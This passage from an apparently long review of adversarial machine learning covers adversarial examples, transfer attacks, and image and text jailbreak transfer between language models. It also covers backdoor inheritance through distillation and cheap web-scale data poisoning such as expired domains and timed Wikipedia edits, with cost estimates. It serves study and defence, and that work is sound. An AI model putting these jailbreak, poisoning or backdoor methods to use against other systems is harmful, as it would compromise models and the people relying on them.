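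In a companion experiment, they removed the fragile features by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 training images so that only features used by an already robust network remained informative. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. Under attack with a budget of 0.25, it kept 48.2% accuracy, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original images. The same training procedure can thus produce a weak or a fairly robust model, depending on the data. However, the robust network that guided the rebuilding had been trained on attacked images, so the method still requires such training.

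*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces several replies published in the journal *Distill*. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He found that this leakage could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the new classes were random. The correction is fair, but leakage poorly explains the version in which each image was relabelled as the next class, because the visible features there point to the wrong answer.

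In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too did well on normal test images. He concluded that the original experiment is one case of a general effect, learning from another model's errors. If a model can learn this much from another model's errors alone, good test accuracy is weaker evidence than it first appears that the alterations contain real features.

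Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't use predictive features. Networks trained on them learned nothing that helped them classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile, predictive features can cause the weakness on their own. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) allows for both kinds of adversarial example, and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for blind spots specific to one set of trained weights.

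### Too little data or too few parameters

A model may also be fragile because it was trained on too few examples or has too few weights. Both explanations predict how many more it would need.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a simple task in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. *It Is All About Data* (2023) summarises their result: a fixed number of examples is enough for good ordinary accuracy whatever the number of dimensions, d, but equally good robust accuracy takes a number of examples that grows like √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, √d is about 55, and for a 224×224 colour image it is about 388. These figures leave out a constant factor, so they can't be used to work out how many photographs a developer should collect.

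The additive argument helps to explain the gap. With few examples, a model's estimate of each class's centre is slightly wrong in every dimension. On an ordinary input these small errors mostly cancel out, and accuracy is fine. An attacker can choose a change to the input that makes the errors add up, so resisting attack requires much smaller errors, and therefore more data. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the gap in this task doesn't depend on the training algorithm or the type of model, and they report a similar gap on image datasets. The size of the gap depends on how the data are distributed.

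A shortage of data alone doesn't explain why a network could learn anything about the new classes from the altered pictures in the *Features* experiment. Ilyas and colleagues see the two accounts as compatible, because a robust model has to ignore many of the useful features in each image, so it learns less from each image and needs more images.

The argument about parameters comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most a model's output can change per unit of change in the input. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

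√(nd / p)

Around n parameters are enough to fit n training examples, but a smooth fit takes around n × d, where d is the number of values in each example. MNIST has 60,000 training digits with 784 values each, so a smooth fit would take about 47 million parameters. With 60,000 parameters the formula gives a constant of 28, and with 470,000 it gives 10, though these figures are again only order-of-magnitude estimates. The law sets only a minimum for the constant, so a model with enough parameters could be smooth, but ordinary training doesn't require it to be.

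The factor d depends on an assumption called isoperimetry. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that under this assumption any smooth function stays close to its average over most of the data, so a model has to be steep to fit many scattered labels. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption, and the bound falls to the order of √(n/p), without the factor d. A model with about as many parameters as examples might then be smooth enough. So the argument about parameters, like the geometric results, depends on how widely real data are spread, which is unknown.

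### Concepts that share space inside a network

Work since 2025 has looked for the cause in how networks store information. A layer that outputs 1,000 numbers has only 1,000 independent directions, but a network may need to represent many more concepts than that. It can fit them in by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. For example, a plane has two independent directions but can hold three concepts if their directions are 120° apart. Moving one unit along any of the three then shifts the reading on each of the others by half a unit in the opposite direction. This interference is usually tolerable because few concepts are present at once, but an attacker can combine many small changes so that their interference adds up on a single concept.

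*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in synthetic settings that this is enough to make a network vulnerable. The input changes found by projected gradient descent matched the best possible ones calculated from the overlaps. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they report only the second effect, with training on attacked images altering the superposition. This would be expected if superposition causes the vulnerability, but also if both have another common cause.

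*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that adversarial examples exist because the set of inputs a network perceives as belonging to a class has far too many dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar in 2014, when they gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise and it assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with more than 50% confidence. A class that includes so much noise extends far beyond real digits, to images in which no person would see a digit.

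### People as a test case

People still classify photographs reliably when each pixel changes by 8/255, which is the best evidence that robust recognition is possible. It is also hard to reconcile with any theory that errors under changes this small are inevitable for every classifier.

The comparison is biased in people's favor in two ways. First, people supply the correct labels, so if an alteration made everyone see a dog instead of a cat, researchers would say that the picture had changed rather than count it as an adversarial example. Second, attackers can compute a network's gradients but not a person's, so human vision has been tested only with attacks developed on other systems, while the worst results for networks come from attacks designed specifically for them.

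Even attacks prepared on vision models have some effect on people. When researchers flashed pictures so briefly that people made mistakes even on unaltered ones, adversarial examples prepared on several vision models swayed their answers. Later experiments used a forced choice, in which people must answer even if they see no difference, so a slight bias shows up as a departure from chance. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that adversarial images systematically influenced people's judgements under these controlled conditions. In a talk on the work, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, one of the researchers explains that the alterations came from an ensemble of vision models and that larger alterations produced a stronger bias. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argue that people can also make sense of images that machines misread, including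 patterns that look like nonsense.

The alterations bias people's choices only slightly, whereas an undefended network fails almost completely. Even so, this small effect is evidence against the idea that all adversarial alterations are arbitrary noise tied to one model's weights. The researchers who ran the forced-choice experiments think that statistical patterns in natural images, to which both people and networks respond, are a more likely cause than the details of network design. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, except that people may also use some of the fragile patterns, though they rely on them much less than networks do.

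### Which models would share the weakness

Most of these explanations can be true together. Faint predictive patterns do more damage when many of them add up, overlapping concepts give them more ways to add up, and too little data leaves a model with extra errors that an attacker can exploit. The main disagreement is over whether models can be made less vulnerable. No training method would help if natural images were spread widely enough for the geometric limits to apply, but human performance suggests that they are concentrated, in which case better training or more data could help.

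The explanations also differ in two ways that matter to an attacker, namely how many models they apply to and whether those models would fail on the same altered inputs.

| Source of the weakness | Models affected | Same failing inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Small effects that add up | Nearly linear models with many inputs | If their weights are similar |
| High-dimensional geometry | Any model that makes some errors on widely spread data | Not necessarily |
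| Fragile predictive patterns | Models trained only for accuracy on similar data | Often |
| Too few examples | Any model trained on a small dataset | More likely if they share the dataset |
| Too few parameters | Any model that is too small for its data | Not necessarily |
| Superposition | Networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions | If they arrange concepts similarly |
| Adversarial bugs | One particular trained model | No |

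Every explanation in the table except the last would make some weakness common to whole families of standard models. Only some of them would let an attacker reuse the same altered image against different models. The strongest case is fragile predictive patterns, because developers who share no code may still train on photographs that contain the same patterns. Nakkiran designed his adversarial bugs not to transfer between models, so an attacker without access to the target's weights or answers could do little with them.

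## When an attack on one model works on another

An attack prepared on a surrogate model needs neither the target's weights nor thousands of queries, but it works only if the altered image also fools the target. Researchers usually measure transfer by the attack's success rate on the target. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) instead define it as the target's loss on the altered input, which lets them calculate how much of an attack's effect should carry over.

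### Gradients that point partly the same way

For one image, let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. The attacker may change the image by a total Euclidean length of ε. If the change δ is small enough for the slopes to stay roughly constant, it raises the target's loss by δ · g, the sum of every pixel's change times its slope. Someone with the target's weights would move along g and raise the loss by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. An attacker who has only the surrogate moves the same distance along ĝ, and raises the target's loss by

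ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The transferred attack therefore achieves a share cos θ of the white-box effect. Demontis and colleagues call this gradient alignment. A budget that limits each pixel separately, such as 8/255, changes the formula slightly, but alignment matters in much the same way.

With a cosine of 0.3 between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, the attacker gets 30% of the white-box effect, even though the gradients are about 73° apart. Making the change 3.3 times as long could achieve the full effect, provided the slopes stay the same over that distance. Two unrelated directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√150,528, or 0.003, so this surrogate is roughly a hundred times better than a guess.

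The weights of the linear scorer in the last section were all +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker who knew them could move the score by 47. Suppose the attacker has only a surrogate, whose weights have the same sign as the target's for 65% of the pixel values (chance alone would give 50%). Then 65% of the attacker's changes push the score the intended way and 35% push it back, so the score moves by 30% of 47, or about 14. The score normally varied by only about 1 between photographs.

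Alignment is one of three factors in the analysis. Another is the length of the target's gradient, which limits what any attack can gain. Developers can shorten it with regularisation, a penalty during training that favours smoother models. The last factor is how much the surrogate's loss depends on its particular training examples. A very flexible surrogate has a bumpy loss, and the attacker's search may climb a peak that would disappear if the attacker retrained the model on a fresh sample. The target is unlikely to have that peak, so simpler models often make better surrogates.

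Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces. For the digits, they trained the target on 5,900 images of 8s and 9s and the surrogate on a different 5,900, and they never queried the target. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients aligned better with the target's. The researchers also used the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Stopping as soon as the surrogate misclassifies an image leaves that image just across the surrogate's boundary, and quite possibly still on the correct side of the target's.

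The formula doesn't explain why two separately trained models would have aligned gradients. The fragile predictive patterns described earlier are one candidate.

### Early findings

Szegedy and colleagues noticed transfer in the work that first described adversarial examples in neural networks. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow showed that attacks could also transfer between different kinds of model, including neural networks, support vector machines and decision trees.

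In the same year, Liu, Chen and colleagues reported in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that altered photographs often made a second network give a wrong label, but almost never the particular label the attacker wanted. Preparing the image on several networks at once made the attacker's chosen label more likely.

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues also asked how many independent directions two models might share. They found that transferable adversarial examples can span a continuous region of about 25 dimensions, according to Cox and Bunzel's *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025). The more dimensions such regions have, the more likely two models' regions are to overlap.

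### Sixty deepfake detectors

Separating the effects of shared designs, shared training methods and shared data requires a collection of models that differ in one respect at a time. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) built such a collection by training 60 deepfake detectors, one for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. A deepfake detector decides whether a picture of a face is authentic or manipulated by AI.

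Three of the backbones were convolutional networks and three were transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates the patches to one another. The pretraining used either ImageNet or a face-recognition task. Four of the five training sets each covered one type of fake: swapped faces, faces made to copy someone else's movements, wholly synthetic faces, or edited faces. The fifth combined all four types.

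Mamede and colleagues then altered 2,000 fake images so that a detector would accept them as authentic, changing no pixel by more than 8/255. They did this for each of 60 detectors, using two attacks, and tested the altered images on the other 59. Each attack therefore had 3,540 pairs of surrogate (the detector used to make the alterations) and target (the detector tested). AutoAttack is a standard set of several attacks. CW-EOT averages its gradient over randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image, so that the alteration does not depend on exact pixel positions. Both attacks succeeded against the surrogate itself more than 99% of the time.

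AutoAttack and CW-EOT did far worse on the other detectors. On average, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT 19.52%, counting only fakes that the target had caught before the attack.

Mamede and colleagues measured the effect of each property by comparing surrogate-target pairs that shared it with pairs that did not, while holding the other properties of both models fixed. For the backbone, for example, they fixed the pretraining and training set of each model and varied only whether the backbones matched. The table gives the average gain in success rate, in percentage points.

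| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training set | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Architecture family only (both convolutional or both transformers) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight gains are statistically significant, but their order depends on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone are sensitive to similar small changes, whereas shared data can lead different designs to learn the same cues. This is a conjecture, because they did not measure gradients. Their explanation would fit how CW-EOT works, because averaging over shifted copies favours patterns that do not depend on exactly how one network processes each pixel.

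In the last row, the two models are different convolutional networks, which people would ordinarily call the same kind of model. This loose resemblance added only 4 to 7 points, whereas using the same backbone added two to six times as much. Attackers benefited more from developers' reuse of particular components and data than from their shared preference for similar architectures.

Mamede and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much chance in training affects transfer. Better detectors might also be harder to fool than the ones they tested, most of which were specialists. On a test set with every family of fake, the tested detectors scored a random fake as more suspicious than a random authentic picture only about 75% of the time on average, and this fell to 63% when the authentic pictures came from another dataset.

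### One surrogate or a whole pool

The averages of 7% and 20% are for an attacker who picks one surrogate knowing nothing about the target and sends one version of the image. Mamede and colleagues also calculated the success rate for an idealised attacker who could use all 59 other detectors as surrogates and both attacks, counting a fake as a success if any of its altered versions fooled the target. That rate averaged 96.37%.

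Stricter rules then barred the attacker from using any surrogate that had the target's backbone or whose training data included all of the target's fakes. The average was still 64.48%. CW-EOT alone reached 62.59%, and AutoAttack alone reached 29.71%.

The low and high figures are both right because, as described earlier, repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. For a detector that learned from one family of fakes, the strict rules leave 30 surrogates and two attacks, or 60 altered versions of each image. If every version had an independent 1.7% chance of working, at least one would work 64% of the time. The real chances are neither equal nor independent, because some surrogates suit a target much better than others and some images are easier to alter. Even so, a 2% success rate in a test with one surrogate is very weak evidence that a detector is robust.

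The 64.48% figure counts only the best version of each image. In practice, an attacker has to find that version, by guessing well or by submitting versions until one gets through. If the service soon suspends the account, the attacker's results would be closer to the lower figures.

The strict rules behind the 64.48% figure still allow the surrogate and the target to share their pretraining, which was the most important factor under CW-EOT, so the figure doesn't measure transfer between unrelated models. An attacker who also lacked shared pretraining would presumably do worse.

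### Models trained to resist attack

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that robust models make good surrogates, even though attacks on them often fail. They assembled 36 network designs, each in an ordinary version and an adversarially trained one (trained on attacked images). To keep the comparison manageable, they tested transfer from eight small surrogates to sixteen larger targets, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

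| Images | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Altered on ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Altered on adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained targets held up fairly well against attacks from ordinary surrogates but very poorly against attacks from one another. Adversarially trained surrogates also produced stronger attacks than ordinary ones when one model was convolutional and the other a transformer, so the effect did not depend on a shared architecture.

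Awad and colleagues looked for the reason by mapping which pixels influenced a model's answer. In a photograph of an ostrich, an ordinary network relied on feather texture and patches of background, while an adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs. If robust models all depend on the parts of an object that people also see, an alteration that disrupts those parts for one model should disrupt them for others. This explanation is plausible, but a few maps of individual photographs only illustrate it.

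Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that whole families of defence share weaknesses. In one experiment, they attacked eight purifiers, which process an image to remove any attack before it reaches the classifier. Two were blurring filters, one was JPEG compression, and five used diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. The researchers prepared the attack images on another diffusion purifier, without access to the eight targets. With a budget of only 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, and between 58.0% and 96.2% for individual purifiers.

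The average includes the classifier with no purifier, but excluding that case lowers the average only to 79.5%. More importantly, Wang and colleagues put the same classifier behind every purifier, and the attacker had that classifier's weights. The result therefore shows that keeping the choice of purifier secret is poor protection for a known classifier, but not that an attacker could break a system whose classifier is also unknown.

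Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer, and their other results support this. When they prepared the attack on a simple blurring filter instead, it succeeded only 7% to 13% of the time against four of the five diffusion purifiers. The attacker needed a surrogate that removed about as much as the target did, so that the alteration would also survive the target's cleaning.

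Transfer among adversarially trained classifiers was much weaker. At 4/255, projected gradient descent attacks prepared on one of four such classifiers fooled another between 1.4% and 13.6% of the time, averaging 5.8%. These rates are low partly because the targets are hard to fool, since even white-box attacks succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. An attack prepared on one of them, a Swin transformer, fooled a different transformer in 13.6% of cases, about a third of the 42.0% that a direct attack achieved. Among four ordinary classifiers, by comparison, an attack that always fooled a ResNet-50 fooled the other three only 2.8% of the time. The robust classifiers therefore had more in common, in the sense that a larger share of the attacks that worked on one also worked on another, but attacks prepared on one still usually failed on the others.

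The same tests show that a shared architecture does not ensure that an attack will transfer. An attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in 0.4% of cases, and an attack on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one in 5.6%. The two networks respond to different things because they were trained differently.

### How much the budget inflates transfer

Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained models nearly collapsed, while Wang and colleagues fooled similar models about one time in seventeen. The budgets explain much of the gap. Awad and colleagues trained their models against changes of 2/255 but attacked them with changes of 16/255, eight times as large. Even at 5/255, a white-box attack cut the adversarially trained models' accuracy to 13% or less, so at 16/255 they were effectively not robust.

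Wang and colleagues criticise this budget, which is common in research on transfer. A large alteration may damage a picture so much that many models misread it, even if the models share no weakness. They measured the effect by preparing attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and trying them on three other ordinary classifiers, under four sets of rules. The table compares plain projected gradient descent with OPS, the most successful of six attacks designed specifically to transfer.

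| What counts as success | Projected gradient descent | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label, 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| A chosen label, 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| A chosen label, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Changing one rule reduces the same attack from fooling most targets to fooling one in seven. The choice of surrogate also matters. When Wang and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as the surrogate, plain projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 16/255 had an average success rate of 78.5% against four ordinary classifiers.

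General damage to the picture is probably not the whole explanation. According to the alignment formula, a larger change compensates for poorer alignment, so at a cosine of 0.25 an attack with a budget of 16/255 would raise the target's loss about as much as a white-box attack with 4/255. This is real transfer, even though the models are only weakly alike. The 11.7% success rate for chosen labels also suggests transfer, because random damage would rarely make a classifier choose one particular label out of a thousand.

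The appropriate budget depends on the attacker's aim. Someone trying to get a fake photograph past an automatic filter may not care if the picture looks slightly grainy. The results at 4/255 are more informative if a person will inspect the picture closely, or if the question is whether two models share a flaw.

### Attacks that stay with one model

An attack does not always transfer between models trained on the same data in the same way. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) studied networks that stand in for a physical simulation. Each network predicts the pressure and flow throughout a heat exchanger of a kind relevant to nuclear reactors, using 102 readings such as the speed and temperature of the fluid at the inlet. The researchers trained four architectures on the same simulations in the same way, and all four reached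 errors of about 1.5%.

The attacker changed a single reading, within its normal range, and succeeded if the prediction moved by more than 30%. A gradient-free search chose the reading and its new value. Changes that worked on one architecture, S-DeepONet, worked on the other three 2% to 6% of the time. Changes found on the other three transferred 6% to 36% of the time.

Roy and colleagues attribute the low figures to differences in design. S-DeepONet reads the heat along the wall as a sequence of positions and is unusually sensitive to the last few, a weakness the other networks don't share. The researchers conclude that combining several architectures would be a natural defence, since an input that misleads one would seldom mislead the rest.

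But single-reading attacks usually failed even when the researchers aimed them directly at a network. At the same threshold, they worked on 9% to 25% of test cases, depending on the architecture. A transfer rate of 6% is low, but it is not far below the direct success rate for some architectures. The test also changed only one input, whereas an attacker who alters an image can combine thousands of weak effects.

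Attacks on language models can also fail to transfer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues worked with more than 40 open models, looking for images that would jailbreak many of them. Gradient-based search readily produced images that worked on the models used in the search, but these images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision backbone or the same language model. Partial transfer appeared only between nearly identical models, such as two stages of one training run.

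This seems to conflict with the deepfake experiment, in which a shared backbone helped a great deal. The attacker's goal may explain some of the difference. A deepfake detector has two possible answers, so any error on a fake is the one the attacker wants. A jailbreak has to make the model write a particular kind of reply, word after word. That is more like aiming for a chosen label, and attacks with that aim transferred poorly in both Liu and colleagues' work and the table above.

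More recent results are mixed for an easier goal, which is to cause any wrong answer. Wang and colleagues attacked systems that answer questions about images. Images designed to fool CLIP, a widely used vision model, fooled systems with adversarially trained vision models at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks transferred between systems with adversarially trained vision models 6% to 12% of the time, compared with 13% to 14% for direct attacks. However, these systems were closely related, because they all used the same language model and their vision models were all versions of CLIP.

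For text, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) came to a similar conclusion in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They studied strings of tokens, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to a request so that the model will comply. Across 13 open models, strings found on one model transferred poorly and inconsistently to others, although earlier work had suggested that they would often transfer. Models trained to refuse using comparisons between better and worse replies were very hard to jailbreak even when the search ran directly on them, while models trained only on examples of good replies were easy to jailbreak. These results cover one kind of automatically generated string, so they don't show whether a request in ordinary words that works on one model will also work on another.

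### Commercial vision services

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the target and knew its labels and how it prepared images. An attacker knows less about a commercial service. It may resize or compress the picture, and it may return several overlapping descriptions, such as "dog", "mammal" and "snout", instead of one label from a fixed set.

An early demonstration made such services look easy to fool, but it used a simple task. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to label training images for their surrogate. Amazon's classifier misread 96% of the altered digits, and Google's misread 89%. The researchers had trained both classifiers themselves on MNIST through the companies' services, and reading small grey digits is much simpler than describing arbitrary photographs.

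Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested major cloud platforms' own vision models in a large study, *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. Transfer attacks worked on these models, but several rules from laboratory studies did not hold. Simpler surrogates were not reliably better, contrary to what Demontis and colleagues had found on smaller tasks. No surrogate architecture was consistently the best either, so an attacker had no dependable way to choose one in advance. The services have changed since 2022, so the study's success rates are a poor guide to current ones.

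A service's owner can choose surrogates better than an outsider can. Cox and Bunzel propose selecting them by a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks respond internally to the same inputs. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. Cox and Bunzel suggest testing with at least one surrogate that scores above about 0.55 and one below about 0.35, because similar surrogates tend to find the same failures. An outsider can't calculate the score without access to the target's internal activations, so they have to learn which surrogates work by sending images to the service. But if the owner built the service on a public backbone, the outsider can skip most of that search by downloading the same backbone.

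## Flaws inherited from shared pretrained models and public data

A company that builds its service on a public pretrained model inherits any flaws in that model. Some of these flaws arise by accident during training, but others may come from an attacker who never had access to the company.

### From public data to finished product

Developers first train most language models on public data, mostly text that programs called crawlers have copied from the web. The result is a pretrained model, which can continue a passage but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers then fine-tune it in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse replies, and in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Many developers also use distillation, in which a student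 model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train several of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models.

A flaw that enters early can reach more products, though it also has to survive more training.

| Where the flaw enters | What can inherit it |
|---|---|
| Public data | Any model trained on those data, whoever trains it |
| Pretrained weights | Any product built from those weights |
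| Fine-tuning data | That model, its later versions and its students |
| A teacher's outputs | Any student trained on them |

Switching suppliers avoids only part of this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems may share, including training data, ancestry and training procedure, and notes that models from different vendors typically still learn from overlapping public data. It cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine leading models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. These errors are common in public code, so no attacker had to plant them.

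### Monoculture in machine learning

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and have in mind employers and lenders who screen applicants. They prove that the group can make worse decisions overall when everyone adopts one algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each of them alone. An applicant wrongly rejected by one lender can normally try another, but this doesn't help if every lender uses the same model.

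In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues widened the definition to include systems that share components, such as training data or a pretrained model. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that this causes the same people to receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker. On standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it, so systems built on the same model don't necessarily make the same errors.

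Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain when shared data must cause shared errors. Suppose 10% of training runs, each on a fresh dataset, produce a model that gets a particular input wrong. Three models trained on independent datasets will all get it wrong only 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. If the three models share a dataset, the result depends on where the error comes from. Errors due to chance in training, such as random starting weights, can differ between runs. But if the errors occur because 10% of datasets contain nothing that would teach the right answer, all three models fail together, and the joint error rate stays at 10%.

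A group that makes up one person in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from a random sample of 1,000 people. Reducing that chance to 0.1% takes a sample about seven times as large, and retraining on the original sample does not add the missing group.

All three studies examine ordinary errors. Attackers search for errors, so the question for security is how much less searching they have to do when systems share a flaw.

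### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of shared vulnerability called systemic adversarial robustness. It equals k/M, where M is the number of models in a pool and k is the smallest number of altered inputs that between them break a chosen share of the pool. A low value means that a few attacks break many models.

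An attacker who can break every model in two pools of four may need more attacks for one pool than the other. If one altered input breaks models A and B in the first pool, and another breaks C and D, two attacks are enough, and the ratio of attacks to models is 2/4 = 0.5. If no input breaks more than one model in the second pool, the attacker needs four attacks, and the ratio is 4/4 = 1. Testing each model separately would not reveal this difference, because the attack success rate would be 100% in both pools.

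Finding the smallest set of attacks is computationally hard, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues approximate it. Their program searches for one input that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. If it never breaks the required share of models, the pool gets a score of 1. A pool of very secure models can therefore get the same score as a pool of weak models with unrelated flaws.

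The first test of the measure used 20 classifiers of handwritten digits. A single teacher network labelled 240,000 images, and all 20 trained on its labels. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially, but the success rate against individual classifiers barely changed.

They then tested language models on 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse. The attack added an automatically generated string to each request, and they counted a model as broken if it gave a harmful reply. The table shows the average number of attacks needed to break every model in the pool.

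| Pool | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

Systemic robustness fell from 0.54 to 0.29 in the smaller pool and from 0.68 to 0.48 in the larger one. Opus accounted for most of the fall in the smaller pool and R1 for most of it in the larger, so neither teacher was consistently more harmful. Parts of the paper list the second teacher as Opus 4.5.

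Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that students acquire shared weaknesses from a shared teacher. The numbers fit that conclusion but also fit others. Each figure is an upper bound on the number of attacks needed, because a better search might break the same pool with fewer. Even if every step of the search were perfect, choosing attacks one at a time could use up to 1 + ln 6 ≈ 2.8 times the true minimum for six models. A more efficient search can therefore lower the count even if the true minimum stays the same. The drop from 3.258 to 3.072 is too small to support any conclusion.

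Fine-tuning may also have made each model weaker. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to, and weaker models take fewer attacks to break whether or not their flaws are related. If each attack independently has a 50% chance of breaking each of six models, breaking all six takes about 4.0 attacks on average. At 60%, it takes about 3.2. The scoring rules can lower the number further, because a model that complies with the plain request counts as broken without any attack.

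The original models in the six-model pool had no safety training to lose, so this explanation needs adjusting for them. Training on a teacher's answers may instead have taught them to answer questions properly, including harmful questions.

Researchers could separate these explanations with a control experiment that trains the same models for equally long on outputs from different teachers, or on text that no model wrote, and checks whether the count falls as far. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report no such control. Their best evidence for shared weakness comes from a third pool, of ten small language models. Training on R1 outputs cut that pool's systemic robustness (at a target of 85% of the models) by 15.0%, but its average individual robustness by only 5.3%. Individual weakness alone would probably not produce so large a gap, though training ten models on any common dataset might.

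### What students learn from a teacher

Other work on distillation supports the same conclusion. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers trained student models on a teacher's replies to harmless requests only. Jailbreaks prepared on a student after distillation transferred to the teacher better than jailbreaks prepared on the same model before it. The students had seen no examples of the teacher misbehaving, so they must have become more like it in some general way. An attacker can exploit this by distilling a surrogate from the target's ordinary answers, much as in model extraction.

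A backdoor is less likely to pass from a teacher model to a student model, because it stays hidden unless the trigger appears. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers that almost always refused to answer when the prompt contained a trigger. Students trained on text from these teachers picked up little of this behavior. Students trained on the teachers' output probabilities, which contain much more information than the text, could pick up substantially more.

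Yet in the same experiments, students inherited some of a teacher's benchmark-related behaviour even from sequences of numbers that had no visible connection with the benchmark, so inspecting the training text would not have revealed the problem. A company that distils a model it doesn't trust is safer using only the model's text, but the new model may still inherit some flaws.

### Altering public datasets cheaply

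An attacker can also plant a flaw in the training data, as Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. The list stays fixed, but the owner of an address can change what it returns. An attacker who buys an expired domain can therefore supply new content to everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the developer sees different data from those the maintainer saw.

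According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), altering 0.01% of LAION-400M this way would cost about $60. The dataset lists some 400 million captioned images, so an attacker would control about 40,000 of them for about 0.15 cents each.

Their second attack doesn't require buying anything. Wikipedia's official snapshots, which many developers use for training, are made by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker who knows roughly when an article will be copied can edit it just beforehand. The edit stays in the snapshot even if volunteers reverse it on the site within minutes.

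### A near-constant number of documents

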